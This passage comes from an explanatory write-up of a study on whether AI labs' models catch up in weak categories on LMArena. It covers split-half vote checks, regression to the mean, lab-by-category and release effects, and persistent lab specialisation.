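The researchers checked this with 116,257 individual votes. They split the votes at random into two halves, calculated every model's rating from each half, and treated the second half as if it came later. The models were the same in both halves, so any apparent catching up could not be real. The false β averaged 0.10 over 20 splits, well below 0.48.

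The correction accounts only for errors from the limited number of votes. A model can also be unusually weak in a category because, for example, its training run went badly for mathematics. Its successor will then probably return to the lab's normal level. If every model's rating in a category were the lab's normal level plus an independent random deviation, the regression would give a β of about 1, even though the lab's normal weakness never changed. The lab-by-category effects absorb that normal weakness, so β measures only how quickly unusual gaps disappear.

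Other results in the study fit this explanation. When Raman and colleagues added an effect for each release, which removes improvements shared by all categories, β rose to 0.95. A stronger rival in a category did not predict a stronger new model there, although it should if labs were responding to competitors. The lab-by-category effects also exaggerate β, because each is estimated from only about nine releases, and almost any series that short seems to return to its own average.

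A lab can therefore catch up in this sense and still remain specialised. Weaknesses that are unusual for the lab tend to fade with its next model, but some of its usual strengths and weaknesses persist for years. The residuals grew at first and then shrank overall in the later part of the period, so the labs' profiles have recently become somewhat less distinct.

A persistent advantage can still have other explanations. LMArena's users may consistently prefer one lab's writing style, and a lab could keep an advantage for as long as it grades its benchmark with its own model. A more informative test for Lab B would combine several of these comparisons. Its next model and the other labs' next models would answer newly written medicine prompts in an outside harness, and graders from outside the labs would mark the answers.
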